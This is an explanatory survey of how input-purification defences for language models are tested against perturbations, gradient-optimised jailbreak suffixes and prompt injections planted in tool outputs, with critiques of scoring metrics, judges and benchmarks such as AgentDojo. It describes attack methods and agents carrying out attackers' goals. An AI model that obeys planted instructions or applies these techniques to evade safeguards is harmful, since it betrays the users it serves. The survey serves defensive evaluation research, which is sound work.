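# Evaluating input-purification defences for language models on open-source and closed-source targets

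## What input purification is and what it defends against

Input purification protects a machine-learning model by having a separate program, the purifier, rewrite or trim each incoming text before the model reads it. The purifier tries to remove any attack hidden in the text while keeping the meaning. The idea comes from image recognition, where researchers used it to remove small, deliberately chosen changes to pixels that make a classifier mistake one object for another. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, traces the text version to a method that masks some of the words and has a language model fill the gaps. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots, the purifier is often a second language model instructed to clean up each input.

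In symbols, the arrangement is y = f(g(x)), where x is the incoming text, g the purifier, f the protected target model and y the answer. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) described defences for image classifiers this way and added the condition g(x) ≈ x, meaning that the purifier should return nearly what it received. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) swaps the letters, using f for the purifier and g for the classifier.

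Lin, Tanaka and Zhao (2024) give a simple example in *Large Language Model Sentinel*. The target model has to label film reviews as positive or negative, and it labels "a fast, funny, highly enjoyable movie" positive. An attacker adds a sad-face symbol after the full stop. The words still praise the film, but the target now answers "negative". Lin and colleagues then put a purifier in front of the target, without changing the target itself. On its first pass, the purifier returns the review with the symbol still attached, although its instructions already include a rule about removing redundant symbols, and the answer stays negative. When they tell the purifier that harmful content remains and what kind to look for, it removes the symbol, and the target answers "positive" again.

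### Three attacks, and what a correct repair looks like

The sad face is a perturbation, a small edit that flips a classifier's label but preserves the text's meaning for a human reader. Lin and colleagues work with edits to characters (a typo, a stray symbol), words (a synonym, a deletion) and whole sentences (a paraphrase, or a meaningless user handle at the end). The purifier succeeds if the target gives the label that fits the original text. It must also leave clean inputs (those that contain no attack) unchanged, without any indication of which inputs are clean.

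Some inputs have no clearly correct purification. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, the attacker inserted "not" into a favourable review and added a random handle. The purifier deleted the handle and kept the "not". Lin and colleagues count this as a failure, but it seems right, since the sentence had become an ordinary unfavourable review. A purifier can also remove words the writer meant, and this mistake is harder to spot. *ExplainableGuard* (2025) presents a purifier that gives a reason for each change. Among its successes is the removal of a final "unfortunately", on the ground that the word contradicted the rest of the text. An attacker may well have added the word, but real reviewers also turn against a film in their last sentence, and a purifier that removes such a turn replaces the writer's opinion with a guess.

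A jailbreak is a prompt that a user gives a model to make it produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) studied a family of jailbreaks in which an optimiser adds 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) of apparent gibberish to a harmful request. They point out that no human checks what goes into a chatbot, so the attacker has little reason to keep the addition small or inconspicuous.

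Here the purifier should remove the trick but leave the harmful request intact, because the target has learned to refuse harmful requests but can only refuse those it recognises. In one of Jain and colleagues' cases, the paraphraser reworded a request for a plan to break into a secure network. This removed the gibberish but left the request just as plainly criminal, and the target refused it. If a purifier had made the wording vaguer, the target might have answered. Changing the input can also weaken refusal directly. When Jain and colleagues split words into unusual fragments, Vicuna, a chat model with downloadable parameters, complied with 11% of harmful requests that contained no jailbreak, up from 6%. In *SoK*, a review of 272 studies, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) use "backfire" for cases where a defence turns a safe answer into a harmful one.

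Gibberish at the end of a prompt is also relatively easy to remove. Hong and colleagues catalogue jailbreaks that wrap the request in a story, encode it, translate it or split it into innocent-looking parts. These prompts contain no separate attack text to delete, so the purifier has to identify the underlying request and restate it plainly, which requires far more language understanding than deleting a suffix.

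In a prompt injection, the user is the victim of a third party who plants an instruction in data that the model will read on the user's behalf, such as a web page, an email or the output of a software tool. For example, someone might ask an assistant to summarise a page of hotel reviews, one of which tells the assistant to recommend a particular hotel. Hong and colleagues attribute the underlying weakness to models following instructions regardless of their source. A correct repair is almost the reverse of the one for jailbreaks. The purifier must remove the planted instruction completely, because a recognisable remnant may still work, and preserve the rest of the page so that the user gets the summary. This is difficult because legitimate documents are also full of instructions, such as the steps in a recipe or a colleague's request for a reply by Friday. To tell these from an attack, a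 purifier needs some idea of what the user wanted.

### Blocking, prompting, retraining

A detector either lets an input through or blocks it. Jain and colleagues tested a perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability. It caught nearly every gibberish suffix but also flagged about one ordinary prompt in ten. A user whose prompt is wrongly blocked gets no answer, while one whose prompt is needlessly paraphrased gets an answer to a slightly different question. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest paraphrasing only the prompts that a detector flags. Practical designs also combine detection and purification. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an input layer that strips stray characters, corrects typos, and rejects requests with characteristic attack patterns. Readers can learn little about purification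 from such a layer's success rate unless the tester switches the rejection off.

Defensive prompting adds text, such as a reminder to ignore any instructions inside a quoted document, but the attack still reaches the target. Hong and colleagues note that the effect of such safety prompts depends heavily on their exact wording. They also group paraphrasing under "prompt modification" with delimiters and provenance markers, which label untrusted text without removing it. A score for "prompt modification" therefore may or may not measure purification.

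Fine-tuning changes the target by further training, often on examples of attacks. This is the standard defence for image classifiers, but it takes far more computation for language models. According to Jain and colleagues, crafting one attack string can take hours on several graphics processors, while one to five gradient computations are enough for an image. Lin and colleagues add that any word in a sentence may have many possible substitutes, so a training set covers only a small fraction of the possible attacks. Purification avoids retraining the target. *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models* (Yoon, Hwang and Lee, 2021) argues for purifying images because the purifier is usually trained independently of the classifier, and so is less likely to lower the classifier's accuracy on clean images.

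This independence matters most to people who use closed models, which they can reach only through the owner's interface. They cannot inspect or harden the model's parameters, but they can edit the text before they send it. Lin and colleagues tested their purifier with Llama 2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) that they ran themselves, and with GPT-3.5, which they accessed through OpenAI. Of the nine defences in Hong and colleagues' experiments, four needed gradients or other internal signals and could run only on the five models the team hosted itself. The other five could run on all eleven models. Keeping a model's parameters secret does not by itself protect it, since jailbreaks optimised on open-weight models often work on closed ones too, as Jain and colleagues note of ChatGPT. Hong and colleagues mention that the purifier can also add delay, cause needless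 refusals and miss the intent of some attacks.

### What the attacker can see

Security researchers grade attackers by their access. In Hong and colleagues' definitions, a black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, a grey-box attacker gets limited extra signals such as the probabilities of words, and a white-box attacker has the architecture, parameters and gradients. Those grades describe one model. With a purifier in front there are two, and the attacker may know one far better than the other. Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *FlowPure*, call an attacker "preprocessor-blind" who has full access to the classifier and no idea that a purifier exists. The labels in the literature do not line up:

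| Label | Knowledge of the purifier | Knowledge of the target | As used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessor-blind | none | full | Collaert and colleagues |
| White-box | full, apart from random draws | full | Athalye and colleagues |
| Grey-box | key parts secret | parameters secret | Jain and colleagues |
| Black-box | queries to the whole pipeline | queries to the whole pipeline | Hong and colleagues |

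The table omits a closed target behind a purifier that anyone can copy because its instructions are in a published paper and the model that runs it is open-weight. This combination is probably common in practice, and it lets an attacker test attacks on their own copy of the purifier first. With full access to a Llama 2 paraphraser, Jain and colleagues found an input that made it reproduce a ten-token attack string exactly instead of rewording it. They expected this to be harder against a hidden paraphraser.

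Researchers disagree about how much knowledge a test should give the attacker. Athalye and colleagues want every threat model to include at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access. Jain and colleagues regard white-box robustness as an aspiration and grey-box robustness as the realistic goal. They argue that anyone who holds a model's parameters can train the refusals away and does not need a jailbreak. This argument is convincing for jailbreaks but does not apply to prompt injection. There, the attacker cannot retrain the victim's copy of an open-weight model, but can download the same parameters and practise on them for as long as they like.

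### The warning from image classifiers

The success of defences for image classifiers has repeatedly depended on how much the attacker knew. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, all of which were claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven appeared strong because of the same flaw in testing. Attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, the direction in which changing the pixels most increases the classifier's error. These seven defences made the gradient useless, so the attacks stalled and the classifiers looked robust.

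Several of the nine were preprocessors. One group of image transformations, including cropping, compression and rebuilding a picture from patches of clean ones, had at best kept accuracy above 60% under attack, but this fell to 0%. PixelDefend, which used a generative model to move a picture towards something more probable, fell from a claimed 46% to 9%. The attack on PixelDefend relied on the purifier hardly altering its input (g(x) ≈ x), which is also what makes a purifier harmless to clean inputs. An attacker can run such a purifier forwards as normal and, when computing the gradient, pretend that it does nothing.

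Both purifiers and attacks then improved. DiffPure, from 2022, adds random noise to a picture and then uses a diffusion model (a type of image generator) to remove the noise and, ideally, the perturbation. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) lists estimates of DiffPure's robust accuracy, the share of attacked pictures it gets right, on the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs. The original evaluation gave 71%, the procedure recommended in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) gave 51%, and the paper's own stronger attack gave 46%. Liu and Wei cite a later figure of 16.8%, from a test in which randomness no longer hinders the attacker. A real attacker would not usually have that advantage, so part of the drop reflects a harsher assumption. Liu and Wei also found that the purified pictures were further from the clean originals than the attacked ones were, so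 any protection DiffPure gave did not come from restoring the picture.

Collaert and colleagues found that DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89% against an attacker unaware of the purifier, but 41% against one with full access to the purifier and classifier. A version of their own purifier, trained on examples of the first attack, fell from 92% to 1%. In *TARO* (2026), two standard diffusion purifiers scored 0.0% under an attack designed for such defences. *TARO*'s new purifier held up much better, though DiffPure also did well in its first tests. *Keep It Real* (2025) concludes more generally that, without strong, tailored tests, defences are often less robust than reported.

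Text may be easier to defend than images. Words can't be adjusted in tiny increments as pixel values can, so an attacker has to search among discrete choices. Jain and colleagues estimated that existing attacks on text need five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks in vision. Their experiments allowed 513,000 model evaluations. In these first tests, they were surprised to find that filtering and paraphrasing worked much better than comparable defences had for images. But they wrote that a markedly better optimiser for text would return language models to a level of security more like that of computer vision.

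## How robustness and clean accuracy are scored

In a classification task every input has a correct label, so a tester only has to count right and wrong answers. Lin and colleagues count them in two ways. Let x be a clean input, x′ the same input after an attack, y the correct label and f the target model. Then:

ASR = (number of inputs with f(x) = y and f(x′) ≠ y) ÷ (number of inputs with f(x) = y)

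Robust accuracy = (number of inputs with f(x′) = y) ÷ (number of all inputs)

The attack success rate (ASR) excludes inputs that the target got wrong before the attack, which robust accuracy includes. Clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs that the target answers correctly. For a defended system, the tester should measure it with the purifier g on, as the share of clean inputs with f(g(x)) = y.

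The ASR formula omits the purifier, g. To score a defended target, the tester replaces f(x′) with f(g(x′)), but the clean answer could be either f(x), from the bare target, or f(g(x)), from the target with its purifier. Suppose the bare target answers 90 of 100 clean inputs correctly, and 45 of those 90 correctly under attack. With the purifier, it answers 86 of the same 90 correctly when they are clean, and 77 of those 86 correctly under attack. For simplicity, assume that all remaining answers are wrong.

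| | Bare target | With purifier |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 86% |
| Robust accuracy | 45% | 77% |
| ASR, reference: the system's own clean run | 45/90 = 50% | 9/86 = 10.5% |
| ASR, reference: the bare target's clean run | 45/90 = 50% | 13/90 = 14.4% |

The purified target has two ASRs because the purifier caused errors on four clean inputs that the bare target had answered correctly. Using the purified clean run as the reference excludes those four from both the numerator and the denominator. The two ASRs can differ much more with a worse purifier. If the target with that purifier answered only 45 of the 90 inputs correctly when clean, and all 45 stayed correct under attack, its ASR would be 0% measured against the purified clean run and 50% measured against the bare one. Its robust accuracy would be 45%, the same as the target's without a purifier.

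The bare run is also an imperfect reference because it counts the four spoiled inputs as attack successes, even though no attacker altered them. A paper can avoid this problem by stating which run it used and reporting clean and robust accuracy alongside the ASR.

Reductions in ASR cause confusion of their own. A fall from 50% to 14.4% is a fall of 35.6 percentage points, or a relative reduction of 71%. Lin and colleagues give their largest reductions as "45.59%" with Llama 2 and "37.86%" with GPT-3.5. Both are percentage points: ASR fell from 66.77% to 21.18% with Llama 2 and from 43.51% to 5.65% with GPT-3.5. In relative terms the order reverses, with reductions of 68% and 87%. (The two results come from different tasks, so neither order ranks the models.)

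### Jailbreaks and the no-attack baseline

Harmful requests have no correct label, so the tester measures the share that end in a harmful answer, which papers also call ASR. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name is misleading, because the figure is usually the share of the attacker's goals achieved, and an attacker may get many attempts at each goal. In one published comparison they examined, a new attack scored 89% with 392 responses per request, while an older attack scored 31% with one.

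If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 1% and K = 392, that is 98%. A purifier that lets through 1% of attempts therefore scores well when each request is tried once, but fails against a user who keeps retrying if the purifier's or the target's output varies between attempts.

Some harmful requests succeed without any jailbreak, and the share that do is the no-attack baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a set of 160 requests on which this baseline ranged from 31% for a Llama 2 chat model to 52% for Vicuna, partly because many of the "harmful" requests were harmless, such as a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Retrying also raises the baseline. When they sent each of the 160 plain requests to Llama 2 fifty times, at a setting that makes its answers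 very random, 83% succeeded at least once. The best purpose-built jailbreak in the original study had scored 88%, though with a different judge.

A purifier's jailbreak ASR means little without this baseline. A purifier should leave the harmful request intact, so one that works as intended can lower the ASR only to the baseline, which may be well above zero. Suppose a target complies with 31% of plain requests and 60% of jailbroken ones. A purifier that lowers the second figure to 33% has removed nearly everything the attack added, even though the remaining ASR is high. A purifier that lowers it to 5% has done something other than restore the request, perhaps garbling it or making the target more inclined to refuse, and it might well do the same to harmless requests.

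The tester also has to measure the baseline both with and without the purifier, because the purifier may weaken refusals by itself. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, splitting words into unusual fragments weakened Vicuna's refusals, and a test that used only jailbroken prompts would not have revealed this.

### Scores for agents

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, for example by reading email and making payments. The usual measures come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that pairs user tasks with attacker goals. Each pair is one security case, in which the attacker plants instructions in the data the agent will read.

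Benign utility = (user tasks solved with no attack present) ÷ (user tasks)

Utility under attack = (cases in which the agent solves the user's task without adversarial side effects) ÷ (cases)

Agent ASR = (cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal) ÷ (cases)

Utility without attacks and utility under attack have different denominators. The first version of AgentDojo had 97 user tasks for the former and 629 cases for the latter, and a task that appears in nine cases carries more weight in utility under attack than one that appears in five. The difference between the two scores therefore reflects both the effect of the attack and the change in weights. *Render Before Reading* (2026) avoids this by keeping the same pairings in its attack-free runs, so it may run a user task several times.

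Definitions also vary between papers. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, define utility under attack as the share of user tasks solved while planted text is present, regardless of side effects. A run can therefore count towards utility even if the agent also carries out the attack, and *SecOPD* (2026) warns that utility and ASR are not mutually exclusive. In one later benchmark, GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs and the attack succeeded in 26.3%, so both happened in at least a fifth of the runs.

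Agent ASR also omits the condition in Lin and colleagues' formula that the target must have been able to do the task. A weak agent can therefore have a low ASR because it rarely completes any task, including the attacker's, and Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models were often easier to attack. Crude defences can also lower ASR by making the agent less able to complete tasks. In *CT0* (2026), a guard made of fixed text patterns stopped all 64 attacks, but the agent completed only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 without a guard.

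### Labels, environment checks and judges

All these formulas assume that someone can tell whether an answer is right or an attack has worked. Exact labels make this easy if the answer is in the expected format. *SecOPD*, which retrains the target to resist injections, includes a manual check of 46 mathematics problems that the original model got right and the retrained one apparently got wrong. In 12 of them, the new answer was correct but the scoring program had misread its format. Only four were reasoning errors. In most of the rest, the model drifted to an unrelated problem or never finished its answer. Some of the apparent loss of clean accuracy from a purifier could also be due to scoring errors.

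For agents, AgentDojo uses environment checks, in which a small program compares the simulated inbox or bank account before and after the run to determine whether the task or the attack succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues preferred this to asking another language model because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) supports this concern, finding that attackers can manipulate such judges and that a judge's resistance depends heavily on its instructions and the model behind it.

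Environment checks can be too literal. Bhagwatkar and colleagues describe a task in which the agent has to send someone a summary, and the check passes only if the recipient's inbox has grown by exactly one message. An agent that sends the right summary and then a second message fails. They corrected such checks, along with planted text that had overwritten information the task needed, and utility under attack for an undefended GPT-4o rose from 60.87% to 72.19%. (They call this a gain of more than 18%, which is the relative figure. It is 11 points.)

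The tester also has to decide how much of the attacker's goal the agent must carry out for an attack to count as successful. *Render Before Reading* reports a strict score, which requires the complete action with the right details, and a relaxed score, which also counts botched attempts. A botched transfer loses no money, but it shows that the planted instruction got past the purifier and the agent obeyed it. The relaxed score therefore seems more informative for judging a purifier.

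Testers judge whether a jailbreak succeeded from the model's response, because there is no external state, such as a bank balance, to check. They search the response for refusal phrases, run a trained classifier on it, or ask a language model to judge it. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight such scorers to the same responses. On 520 responses from Llama 3, the scorers gave ASRs from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human reader's labels gave 5.0%. Two of the scorers ranked Llama 2 and Llama 3 in opposite orders of safety, although the human labels showed almost no difference between the models.

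Some of the disagreement between scorers came from errors, such as OpenAI's moderation tool flagging refusals because they mentioned bombs. Scorers also differed on what counts as harm. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear, which two scorers flagged for violence and two others treated as parody. The ASR also depends on the cutoff. One judge rated responses from 1 to 5, and the ASR was 4.6% when ratings of 3 and above counted as successful attacks, but 1.3% when only 5s did.

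Wan and colleagues measured agreement with the human labels by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. The scorers' kappas ranged from 0.21 to 0.81. The human labels came from a single annotator, so they are more a reference point than ground truth.

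Earlier tests of automatic judges were more encouraging. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three experts on 88 of 100 responses, although a keyword-style scorer wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. It ran five attacks on four open-weight models and had people label 6,642 of the outputs that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful. By its counts, only 1,437 were harmful. Four other judges did little better than guessing on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs.

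The two findings are compatible because the second study had discarded every output the first judge considered safe, including the obvious refusals that any judge gets right. A judge can be correct about most outputs and still be close to useless on the flagged ones, which make up the ASR. *A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision, the share of its flagged outputs that are truly harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported ASR ranked lowest after this correction.

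For purifiers the correction needs care, as a formula from Chouldechova and colleagues makes clear. If α is the true success rate, then on average:

Reported ASR = (true-positive rate × α) + (false-positive rate × (1 − α))

If a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, a true harmful rate of 50% without a purifier is measured as 47.5%, and the judge's precision is 95%. If a purifier then cuts the true rate to 2%, the measured rate is 6.7%, and about three quarters of the flagged answers are harmless. Even a perfect purifier would leave the measured rate at about 5%, and correcting it with the precision measured on the undefended model would change almost nothing. The judge's error rates may also shift, since a paraphrased prompt can draw a differently worded answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not test outputs from behind a paraphraser, so the size of any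 such shift is unknown.

### INFUSE's test of its judges

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of command-line agents, includes the most thorough check of judges for prompt injection. A single judge, GPT-4o-mini, classifies each run from its record, according to whether the planted instruction changed what the agent did. Three people labelled 219 runs without seeing any judge's verdict. The single judge agreed with their consensus at a kappa of 0.53 and missed 24 of the 60 runs they considered compromised. A majority vote of three judges from different companies reached a kappa of 0.92, compared with 0.85 among the people themselves.

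Nguyen and colleagues chose 100 of the 219 runs because the committee had been split on them, so the single judge would probably do better on an ordinary sample. It is also unclear whether the judge flags too many runs or too few. It flagged fewer of the labelled runs than people did (23.7% against 27.9%), but on a broader sample of 2,996 runs it flagged more than the committee (19.5% against 17.6%). It was slightly lenient towards models from its own family, by 2.4 points. When Nguyen and colleagues had it score 388 runs a second time, its verdict changed on about one in ten.

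INFUSE also has environment checks, whose results differed from the judge's on 10.8% of runs. In most of these runs, the judge reported a compromise and the check did not, typically because the agent had started on the attacker's goal without completing it. In the rest, the agent had usually done something innocent, such as writing a file, that matched the check's pattern.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that a committee's judges can agree almost unanimously and still be wrong. INFUSE's judges had an easier task because they knew the planted instruction and could look for its effects in a list of actions, whereas a jailbreak judge has to decide whether a text is harmful. The 0.92 is therefore good evidence for using committees in injection tests, but weak evidence for using them elsewhere.

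### When no attack succeeds

Several purifiers have an ASR of zero on at least one benchmark. If each attack independently had probability p of succeeding, the chance that all n attacks fail would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate, which is close to 3/n. A later version of AgentDojo has 949 cases, so an ASR of zero there is compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.3%. For the 64 attacks in *CT0*, the bound is 4.6%.

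Papers rarely print this bound. Bhagwatkar and colleagues give the ASR of their purifier on AgentDojo as 0.00 ± 0.00. The ± 0.00 reflects only that every run had zero successes, and it doesn't limit how high the true rate could be. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reports 0.91% for one retrained model, with an interval from 0.30% to 2.42%, and 0.00% for another, with no interval. These percentages are consistent with a test of 330 cases. In a test of that size, the two models would differ by three successful attacks, and zero successes would allow a true rate as high as 0.9%.

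Even the 0.3% is too optimistic, because benchmark cases are not independent. Debenedetti and colleagues built theirs by pairing each user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, so the first version's 629 cases came from 97 user tasks and 27 goals. If the cases were independent, zero successes in 629 would be consistent with a true rate of up to 0.5%. If the attacker's goal alone decided the outcome, there would in effect be only 27 trials, and the bound would be about 10%. The actual bound lies somewhere between these figures. Testers also often use a single attack wording for all the cases, and these bounds do not cover wordings they did not try. The cases are unevenly spread as well. *SecOPD* lists 560 of the 949 under one simulated office, which therefore dominates any overall figure.

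A better interval treats the task as the unit. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) compares two systems within each task, averages the differences for that task, and repeatedly resamples the tasks at random to see how much the overall average varies. One control program lowered utility by 13 points, with an interval from 0 to 25 points, because results changed on only 3 of 24 tasks. In *CT0*, a similar calculation put one model's ASR 14.1 points below another's, with an interval from 29.7 points lower to 1.6 points higher.

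*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* warns testers not to count runs that never took place as failed attacks. Runs that stop early need the same caution. The lowest ASR in INFUSE, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, came from runs that hit a spending limit, and Nguyen and colleagues say not to interpret it as robustness.

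## The benchmarks and attack suites, and their known faults

A purifier's score depends heavily on the test set. Jailbreak tests use lists of harmful requests, injection tests use documents or simulated tools with planted instructions, and separate sets of harmless prompts measure how much the purifier harms ordinary use.

| Test set | Contents | How it decides success | Utility measure |
|---|---|---|---|
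| AdvBench | about 500 harmful requests | originally, no refusal phrase in the response | none |
| HarmBench | 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text only | trained classifier | none |
| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar topics | language-model judge | needless refusals |
| SEP | short tasks with an unrelated instruction in the data | a telltale word in the answer | not for the user's task |
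| InjecAgent | 1,054 prepared tool outputs | agent calls the attacker's tool | none |
| AgentDojo | 97 user tasks, 949 attacked cases | program inspects the final state | yes |
| Agent Security Bench | 400 attacked cases | agent calls an attacker's tool | yes, but crude |
| tau-bench with added attacks | customer-service conversations | final database state; leaked data | yes |
| AlpacaEval | 805 ordinary instructions | judge compares the answer with a reference model's | answer quality |
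| XSTest | 250 harmless prompts that look harmful, 200 harmful ones | model complies or refuses | needless refusals |

### Harmful requests and harmless ones

AdvBench, which Andy Zou and colleagues released in 2023, consists of one-sentence requests, many of them near-duplicates. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine different test set-ups in earlier papers and designed *HarmBench* to be broader and more standardised. Its 400 text behaviours comprise 200 self-contained requests in the style of AdvBench, 100 requests for copyrighted text and 100 "contextual" requests, which come with background material, such as a profile of a voter whom the model is asked to target with personalised disinformation. Contextual requests are a harder test for a paraphraser because much of the harm lies in details that a paraphrase may drop.

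For an attack that produces N prompts x₁ … x_N aimed at a behaviour y, HarmBench defines:

ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Here c is a classifier that returns 1 if the response exhibits the behaviour and 0 otherwise. With a purifier, f(xᵢ) becomes f(g(xᵢ)), but y should remain the original behaviour. Hong and colleagues found that HarmBench's classifier can label the same response differently when the behaviour is described differently. Giving the classifier the purified request as y may therefore change the ASR even if the responses stay the same.

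Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the number of tokens the target may generate could shift ASR by up to 30% when the scorer searched for set phrases. They fixed the limit at 512 tokens. Papers that use different limits are hard to compare, and a purified run needs the same limit as its baseline.

Neither AdvBench nor HarmBench includes harmless requests, so a purifier that turned every prompt into nonsense would get a perfect score on both. Hong and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in practice, where a low ASR sometimes meant the target had failed to carry out a disguised request rather than become safer. JailbreakBench partly fills the gap with 100 harmless requests, which show whether a defence makes the target refuse too often.

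AlpacaEval and XSTest do this job more thoroughly. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the target's answer to a reference model's, so it can detect a drop in answer quality when a paraphraser has made the question less clear. XSTest contains prompts that a cautious model may refuse because of one word, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. A purifier could make these refusals less likely by choosing a plainer word, or more likely by choosing a more alarming one.

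A jailbreak test needs an attack as well as the requests in these sets. The best known attack is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which Zou and colleagues published with AdvBench. It produced the gibberish suffixes in Jain and colleagues' experiments. GCG searches for a string of tokens that makes the target likely to begin its answer by agreeing, and uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to try. The search needs a model's parameters, so attackers run it on open-weight models and then try the result on closed ones.

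JailbreakBench also keeps a public archive of attack prompts. Reusing them takes little effort and makes results easier to compare, but a suffix from an archive is a static attack, optimised before the purifier was in place. Testing with it shows whether the purifier breaks that string, not whether an attacker could find another that still works after purification.

### Planted instructions

SEP, the simplest of the injection sets, adds an unrelated instruction to a passage that the model should only process, then checks the answer for signs that the model obeyed. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, object that real attackers do not plant instructions like these, such as a request to name the world's longest river. Such a request is also easy for a purifier to spot because it is unrelated to the surrounding text.

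InjecAgent puts the injected instruction in the output of a software tool. The attacks are designed either to harm the user directly or to steal private data, and each has a plain version and an "enhanced" version that adds an emphatic order to ignore everything else. The tester gives the agent a prepared tool output, rather than having it fetch one, and observes what it does next.

AgentDojo runs each task in full, in one of four simulated environments: an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. The hardest tasks need up to 18 tool calls. In Debenedetti and colleagues' first version, the office had 40 user tasks and 6 attacker goals, which made 240 cases. It now has 560 cases, which accounts for the whole increase in the benchmark's total from 629 to 949.

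Because of this growth, the averaging method affects the overall ASR. For an undefended GPT-4o, Bhagwatkar and colleagues report an ASR of 11.6% in the office environment, 26.9% in travel, 37.7% in banking and 60.6% in Slack. Their overall figure of 34.2% weights the four environments equally. Weighting every case equally would give about 23%, and a defence's gain in percentage points would shrink accordingly.

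According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo can also test whether an agent achieves the attacker's goal when the user openly requests it. Papers seldom report this control. If the agent fails this test, its resistance to the injection is weak evidence that the defence works.

Agent Security Bench splits each request into two sub-tasks, and the agent picks tools for each. Its "combined" attack uses several standard ways of phrasing an injection in a single text. Tau-bench originally tested only usefulness, in long conversations where the agent has to follow a company's rules. Bhagwatkar and colleagues added data-stealing attacks to it, which succeeded against an undefended GPT-4o 56% of the time. Without attacks, the agent completed only 52% of the tasks, compared with 83% on AgentDojo, so tau-bench has fewer successes that a defence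 could disrupt.

Papers often combine results from several of these sets. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen et al., 2025) averages its purifier's ASR over SEP, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, using the most successful attack on each, and averages utility over AgentDojo and AlpacaEval 2. Only AgentDojo appears in both averages, so the headline security and utility figures mostly come from different tasks.

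### AgentDojo's overwritten bills and strict checks

In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill. The planted instruction replaces the contents of the bill, including the amount and the account number. An agent that ignores the instruction has nothing to pay and fails the task. An agent behind a perfect purifier also fails, because the purifier deletes the instruction and passes on an empty bill. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found several tasks like this and fixed them by placing the instruction next to the original content.

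Overwriting a document's original text with an injection limits the utility a defence can achieve under attack. A purifier that removes only the injected instruction has no original text left to preserve, so it appears no better than a detector that discards the whole document.

The strict utility checks distort the comparison in the other direction, exaggerating how much utility the purifier preserves. Under the check that allows exactly one new message in a recipient's inbox, an agent that does its job but also obeys the attacker may fail because it sent an extra message. An undefended agent is more likely to fail this way than one that never saw the planted instruction, so the check lowers the undefended score more.

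The repairs raised the undefended GPT-4o's utility under attack by 11 points, and the exaggeration seems to have been the larger effect. Bhagwatkar and colleagues' own purifier beat the undefended agent on this measure by 7.1 points on the original suite, but by only 0.4 points on the repaired one. Some of the change may be noise, because the purifier's utility in the travel environment fell by four points after the repairs, which neither fault explains.

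The agent with the purifier was still clearly more secure, since the undefended agent's ASR barely changed (34.2% before the repairs and 34.3% after). But the repaired utility score no longer reflects that advantage. In the Slack environment, the undefended agent now solves the user's task in 84.8% of cases and carries out the attack in 59.7%, so it must do both in at least 44%. The utility score counts these cases as successes, though a user would hardly agree if the agent summarised an article correctly but also sent a colleague a phishing link.

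*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds, and that few of the documents contain instructions the agent ought to follow. A purifier that deleted every instruction would therefore lose little utility on AgentDojo. There are exceptions, and Wang and colleagues, the developers of DataFilter, mention an email with a legitimate to-do list. Li and colleagues also object to where some injections are placed. In one task, the injected text is in the main body of a website belonging to Dora, an acquaintance of the user who would have no reason to attack anyone. The purifier has to guess whether Dora or an intruder wrote it.

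### Forced tools in Agent Security Bench

Agent Security Bench counts an attack as successful when the agent calls one of the attacker's tools. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that the benchmark adds these tools to the agent's selection for each sub-task, even if the agent did not choose them. In a real injection, the planted text would have to get the agent to pick the tool. They changed the benchmark so that the agent chooses freely from the full set of tools, including the attacker's.

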